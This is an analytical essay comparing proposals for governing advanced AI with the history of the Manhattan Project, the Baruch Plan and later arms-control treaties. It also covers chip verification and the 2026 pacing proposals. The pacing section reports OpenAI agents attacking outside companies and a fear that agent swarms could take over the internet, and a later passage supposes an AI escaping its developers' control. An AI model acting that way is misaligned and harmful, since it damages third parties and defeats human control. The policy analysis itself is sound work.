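
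Aschenbrenner puts more weight on security. He thinks no private company can protect its models against a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that only the government can vet and monitor staff closely enough and physically defend the data centres. He considers this almost a sufficient reason for a state project. The Manhattan Project is a strange precedent for this argument, because Soviet spies got the plans. Germany and Japan did not, but Wellerstein thinks this was mostly because they had hardly any spies in the United States, and they missed several prominent leaks. A modern government would probably guard a trained model better than a start-up does, but we can't infer from the 1940s that it would guard one well enough.

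Aschenbrenner's argument about public authority is stronger. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but cannot legally own a complete one. He argues that if superintelligence were as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, its control should not depend on a chief executive's judgement. He adds that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

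During the war, a few officials controlled the bomb, and most elected politicians did not know it existed. The institutions that oversee American nuclear weapons mostly date from after the war. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) traces them from the Atomic Energy Commission to the present Energy Department. Poneman thinks the comparison between AI and fission breaks down quickly, but that these institutions could still be useful for AI.

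### What secrecy cost

In 2013, someone seemed to call for a new Manhattan Project almost every week. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) lists proposals for one on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. People who use it usually mean a big government investment in science. Wellerstein objects that this usage leaves out the secrecy, which affected everything about the original project.

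Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the Manhattan Project's budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion. When members of Congress asked what was consuming so much labour and material, officials sent them away. One of them, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House but relented. Eventually the administration told a small group of politicians about the project, and they approved further funding requests and kept their colleagues quiet.

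Wellerstein thinks this hid drift in both the project's cost and its purpose. Bush estimated in 1942 that it would cost $400 million, and it cost five times that. Officials began the project to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, but came to assume that they would use the first bombs they had against Japan, which had none. Fewer than a dozen people were allowed to discuss wartime policy. The committee that considered what would happen after the war did not exist until May 1945, and the United States ended the war without a coherent domestic or international policy on atomic energy.

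The Manhattan Project's secrecy is hard to separate from its speed. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its estimated cost rose to $12 billion. If the bomb project had needed open votes in 1943, when its costs were multiplying and it had no working method of enriching uranium, it might well have lost one. Aschenbrenner accepts that a new project should not exclude Congress, and suggests that the Senate should confirm its leaders. That would make them more accountable than Groves was, but it would also make the project easier to delay or cancel, as Gil is finding with a much smaller programme.

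Wellerstein thinks only a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb could justify a second Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner believes that a Chinese superintelligence would be such a threat, so he could accept most of Wellerstein's history and still want the project. They would then disagree about the danger from China, and the United States misjudged the same kind of danger from Germany in 1942.

### Five differences, seven years later

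*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) gives five reasons why the comparison fails. At the time, the biggest national AI strategies came to less than $2 billion, and AI has changed enough since then that we can check those reasons.

| What the bomb had and AI lacked in 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-understood basic science | Still no theory of intelligence, but developers have made rapid progress without one |
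| A clear technical problem with an unmistakable test of success | Researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI |
| The leading experts working together on one project | A few companies employ many of the best people, but compete with each other |
| A level of funding that only a rich state could provide, probably only in wartime | Four companies invest nearly six times the bomb's peak share of GDP |
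| Urgency from fear of the Nazis | Officials and executives talk of a race, but Congress has not funded a state project |

Their point about money has held up worst, because they thought the world might invest as much in AI over several decades as the United States had in the bomb, and companies now spend many times that amount every year. Their claim about basic science was reasonable, but it led them to expect too little because they assumed a large investment would be risky until someone understood the principles of intelligence. They also overstated how complete the physics was in 1942.

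The lack of a clear test of success is a serious problem for anyone designing a government AGI project. The Army was the bomb's only customer, so Groves could judge every decision by whether it brought a usable weapon closer. AI companies choose their research partly to please more than a billion users, and a government that merged the companies would lose practical feedback if it stopped serving those users. It would also have to define what it was building, because without an agreed definition officials could declare success too early or keep asking for a larger model.

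The organisation of the work also differs. Most of the Manhattan Project's employees did not know what they were making, and the war allowed the government to direct scientists to a remote laboratory. Martin and Halina doubt that a modern state could demand such obedience from people who work for private companies in peacetime. Workers who disliked the terms could take another well-paid job, possibly abroad.

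They see one strong similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI development. The scientists who built the bomb could not control how the government used it, and they expect AI developers to have the same problem. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after the company refused certain military uses suggests they were right. They propose the electrical grid as an alternative analogy. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, and governments later had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale.

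### Would Apollo be a better model?

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a very large national programme modelled on Apollo, which was public and under civilian control.

Their main reason is public trust. They point out that nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They fear that a secret military project would turn people against AI too. They also agree with Jeffrey Ding that a country gains most by spreading a technology through its economy, which secrecy would hinder. They warn that China might win a race to build power stations and data centres, because it is very good at construction. This argument looks weaker now that chips are the main thing holding China back.

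Chessen and Martell would have the programme teach people to use AI, provide small businesses with advisers like those American farmers already have, and fund safety research. It would also expand the electricity supply and collect data on how experts solve hard problems. These may all be good ideas, but together they do not look much like Apollo. NASA had to land a person on the Moon and return them safely by the end of the decade, and the scholarships and useful inventions were side effects. Apollo and the bomb each had a single customer and an unmistakable test of success, and a programme to spread AI through schools, clinics and small firms would lack both.

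Apollo was also part of a contest with the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time thought it was extravagant propaganda. He suggests the Human Genome Project as another model, since it brought together government laboratories, universities and companies and mainly produced tools for later research. The genome project is less glamorous than Apollo but closer to what Chessen and Martell propose, and to Genesis.

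The choice of historical model could still affect how China responds. Chessen and Martell think that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort would make a dangerous race less likely. This framing might help a little, but Chinese officials would presumably pay more attention to how much compute the project had and who could use the results.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived too fast for rivals to catch up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents.

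Even if all that is true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. If China could steal the research, the American lead would disappear; otherwise, it might attack the data centres while it still had the chance. China would not react this way if it did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety.

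Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. If AI improved fast enough to overwhelm every other military, there would also be very little time to work out how to control it. And whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over China. Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and the same worry applies to the head of a secret state project. This concern is more than theoretical, since in Wellerstein's account a handful of people decided how to use the bomb.

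They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. So a state should hold back whenever

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

With these numbers, a state needs to be only a little more than 11 per cent confident in its rival, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

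The result depends heavily on the 2, the value of being the only one to race. Raising it to 8 raises the required confidence to a third. Above 10, a state should race whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People disagree about this value, and the model can't settle it. Those who expect a racing state to lose control, start a war or end up as a dictatorship will choose a low number. Aschenbrenner hopes that a democratic leader would keep control and use its lead to make everyone safer, so he would choose a much higher one.

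Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that an agreement on mutual restraint would be too easy to break. If a lead of months could be decisive, he argues, each side would fear that the other was about to race ahead. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*, published later, since a state that expects racing to end in disaster has little to gain by cheating. But both governments would have to expect disaster, and each would have to believe that the other did too.

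The 1940s support the warning about theft better than the warning about attack. Stalin stole the plans for the bomb but did not attack the American project, and the Allies sabotaged Germany's programme only when they were at war. A rival might behave differently if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence. They add that an unjustified fear of losing it could still make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

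Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who want a state project in order to win a decisive race. Someone could want one for better security or public control and doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, raises a more practical question for both groups, namely which hard step the government could stop China from repeating. The software that companies build around a model is easy to reproduce, so the best candidate is probably the production of advanced chips. The government can restrict chip sales without running a laboratory.

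### Control without a state project

In 2026 the American government gained considerable power over AI companies without merging or buying them. In June an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that, in practice, companies now need the government's permission.

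These measures partly meet Aschenbrenner's demand for public authority, since a chief executive can no longer count on releasing a powerful model whenever he likes. They also resemble the history of the electrical grid, which private companies built before the state took control of parts of it. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a government project would begin this way, with agreements that are voluntary only in name.

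Testing before release leaves important gaps, though. A company can use a new model for its own research for months before asking to sell it, and AI that speeds up AI research would have its first effects during that time. Thieves could also steal the model before officials had seen it. The government could address both problems by inspecting models during training and helping companies protect them, which would be a much smaller step than a merger.

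The new system already has one of the faults Wellerstein found in the old one. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of how the system works. If people cannot see what the government tests for or why it blocks a model, they cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public, favouring a company or punishing one.

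Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI began to improve itself, because someone would have to make life-or-death decisions every week on ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's experience in June shows officials can remove a model from the market quickly. Judging the safety of the next training run is much harder, and Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident a government project could do it either.

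## Does the record support international control?

The American government can hold back American AI companies, but it has no such power over Chinese ones. Officials in Washington had a similar problem after Hiroshima, because they could control their own bomb factories but expected other countries to build some too. Many of them came to favour international control, which meant placing the dangerous parts of the technology under an international body. The attempt had collapsed by the end of 1946, and less ambitious agreements followed over the next decades. People who propose international agreements on AI borrow from both the failed attempt and the later agreements.

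### From Bohr to Baruch

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted talks on controlling atomic energy to begin before the bomb existed. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open the talks. He warned that there would otherwise be an arms race. He did not say how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came to see him as a possible security risk.

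In November 1945 Vannevar Bush worked out a process in stages. Countries would first share basic research. United Nations inspectors would then visit mines and factories while governments gradually exchanged more practical information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and every plant able to make material for a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the Authority. The Authority would research weapons because otherwise, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, it might not know enough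 to recognise new threats. Its plants would be spread across several countries, so no country would have them all if the scheme broke down.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and changed it considerably. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days later.

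| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | Private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Inspection | The Authority inspects civilian plants | Starts with a survey of Soviet resources | A UN committee checks compliance |
| Punishment | No automatic penalty | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country applies its own laws |
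| Veto in the Security Council | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |

In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

### Why the plan failed

Baruch and the Soviets argued most about the Security Council veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whatever the Council decided.

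The order of the stages was a much bigger problem. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, which were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to give up both while the United States kept making bombs. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault, because it required the Americans to disarm almost at once and then trust a weak inspection system. Because only the United States had the bomb, it was very hard to find a sequence that both governments would consider safe.

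Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to aim a preventive attack on the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

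Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think that the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. In their view, success would have required a very different world, such as one where the two countries had equal forces or fewer quarrels in Europe. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

This conclusion makes the episode less useful as a warning about AI. If several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, we can't tell from its failure which would defeat another agreement. Some were specific to 1946; today's great powers, for instance, know far more about each other, and their economies are less opposed. The problems of sequence and inspection are more general, and anyone drafting an AI agreement will have to deal with them.

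The episode also shows how quickly official opinion can change. Less than two years after Roosevelt ignored Bohr, the American government formally offered to give up its bombs. But much of the official support for international control was shallow. Baruch and his advisers backed it only on terms that required little of the United States, and dropped it when the Soviets refused. Domestic politics weakened the effort further, because the scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over a law on who would run atomic energy at home.

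### What worked later

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, based on this history, that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single international monopoly, and the later agreements support that view.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, owns no enrichment plants. Countries keep their own plants, declare how much nuclear material they hold, and let the agency check those declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and tries to notice in time if that much goes missing.

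The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made these inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. These members promised not to acquire any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries relied on a superpower's protection and had less need of their own bomb. The treaty also has obvious gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

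The superpowers also agreed to limit their own arsenals. The SALT agreements of 1972 capped the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, so neither had to admit the inspectors whose access had been the obstacle to Baruch's plan. But the agreements did not cap warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that SALT still helped make real reductions possible. Soviet and American inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987, more than forty years after Baruch's speech. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

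These agreements came only after both superpowers had the bomb and neither expected to win a nuclear war. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

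An agreement to limit AI may be harder to reach than one to limit nuclear weapons. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having.

### Are chips like uranium?

Most plans for verifying compliance with an AI agreement rely on a comparison between advanced chips and uranium, which is more accurate in some respects than in others.

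| | Material for a bomb | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gives off radiation, and enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can collect | One chip is easy to hide, but a large data centre is not |
| Supply | Many countries have uranium, though few enrich it | One Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, with machines from one Dutch company |
| Telling dangerous use from safe use | Inspectors can measure enrichment | The same chips do both, so inspectors must find out what they are computing |
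| Amount needed | Fixed by physics, for a given design | Falls as training methods improve |
| Copying the finished product | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the file can copy a model |

The best argument for controlling chips is that their supply is concentrated, and in this respect they are easier to control than uranium. But the Americans were too confident that they could control uranium. They secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore, and Groves thought that the Soviets would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use their own ore. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His estimate is better supported than Groves's was, but he also said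 that China was ordering few American chips while it tried to build its own. Export controls may encourage a second supply chain that inspectors would find much harder to track.

Checking what chips are doing is difficult but may be possible. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. By tracking who owned the chips, inspectors could also look for chips whose computing time the developer had not accounted for. The method depends on chips that owners cannot tamper with.

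Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is fairly hopeful about verifying AI treaties if two conditions are met. Researchers must develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments must set up a partial inspection system early, with the legal powers to expand it quickly. The first condition matters because an inspector who could see a model's weights could steal them. A similar risk of exposing secrets defeated inspection in 1946. The location of data centres is less sensitive, since satellites already show where the large ones are.

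In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of check, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had a similar weakness. Its drafters hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that it would work in a power station but not easily in a bomb. They admitted that a determined country might undo this, and the idea proved impractical. An AI agreement that relied on untested chips could have the same problem.

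The last two rows of the table are the most serious for AI. Suppose that an agreement caps the compute in any training run and that software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their cautious scenario. After five years, a run within the cap could achieve what would once have taken

2.5⁵ ≈ 98 times as much compute.

Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would then restrict more developers. A cap also wouldn't affect models that people had already copied. Controlling chips could therefore delay the spread of a capability, perhaps by several years, but couldn't prevent it indefinitely.

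### An agency, a laboratory or a threat

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect large data centres and test the most powerful models. However, the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China from the start, because the most powerful models are there. It would therefore be closer to the agency proposed in the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA.

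Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep chips from countries that didn't join. This could work among American allies, but if China didn't join, it would see the members as a club formed to hold it back. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals won't consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

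Others propose a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre that European governments founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines none of them could easily afford alone. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. If a joint AI laboratory published how to build the most powerful AI, it would spread the danger, and if it kept its work secret, it would have little in common with CERN. It would also be one more competitor unless governments stopped everyone else from doing the same work, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Authority would have done. And it would be expensive, since the four big technology companies now spend more in six hours than it cost per year to build CERN's largest machine. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid most of these problems, but it would not slow the race.

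*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrent that doesn't require much trust between rivals. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the threat that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and end by bombing data centres. The paper urges governments to make the threats clear in advance, so that an attack would not lead to a wider war by mistake.

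Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack, but a government sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to strike first, based on a guess about what the rival's computers were about to produce. AI research has been speeding up gradually, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that a bid for dominance has begun. The attacker might hit an ordinary commercial data centre, or destroy the right one after someone had copied the model elsewhere. Sabotage can also push a project into secrecy. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq went on to run the secret programme that inspectors missed. The threat of sabotage may still make governments more cautious, but it would be reckless to depend on it.

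### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce those risks.

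His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with much the same access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with their governments' help;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China.

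Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay, but Beijing did not. The essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). China's objection resembles the Soviet one in 1946. Amodei says his plan would preserve the American lead, and it is hard to see why China would help with that.

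But Amodei's plan improves on Baruch's in one way, which is that its first two steps would open the leading American companies to inspection without waiting for China, whereas Baruch wanted the weaker side to reveal its secrets first. If the evaluators' methods worked at those companies, American negotiators could offer China inspection terms that their own side had already accepted.

The plan has met resistance at home too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November proposals "regulatory capture". As in 1946, a dispute over domestic law has become mixed up with the question of what to offer a rival.

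### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts thought a slowdown agreement was unlikely before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The two leaders did not agree to one, but they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither contains a promise about systems far more capable than people. The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", but that is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese statement just says AI.

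In November Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

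These steps are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the Baruch Plan, because they do not limit what either country can build. Still, the hotline came nine years before SALT, and governments that warn each other about accidents may find it easier to discuss limits later. Even sharing test methods could be difficult. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, which found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining a safeguard can reveal how the weapon works. A good test for dangerous AI abilities might similarly reveal how to produce them.

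### Does agreement need another Hiroshima?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Hiroshima and the war created both conditions in 1945, which led to a serious proposal for international control but no treaty. Hiroshima also persuaded Stalin to build his own bomb as fast as he could.

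The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did more for cooperation. It frightened both governments, and within a year they had agreed to set up a hotline and ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both already had the bomb, so neither could treat the crisis as a reason to catch up. An AI disaster could encourage either cooperation or a race. If a system escaped its developers' control and did damage in two rival countries, it might frighten both governments equally. If one country used AI to disable the other's defences, the victim would probably race to catch up.

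Some agreements have not needed a disaster. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either had stationed any there. The promise was easy to make because missiles on the ground were more useful. Governments might likewise agree early to keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since they gain little from automating it. Slowing the development of AI would mean giving up far more, and a shock may well be necessary before they agree to it.

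The OpenAI incident was a small shock that hurt nobody, but it helped turn Amodei from an opponent of slowing down into an advocate of it. A worse accident could make both governments willing, for a few months, to negotiate, as American officials were in early 1946. They would then need working inspection methods, which take years to develop. They could begin now by keeping a register of large chip sales and testing inspections at a few data centres whose owners volunteer.
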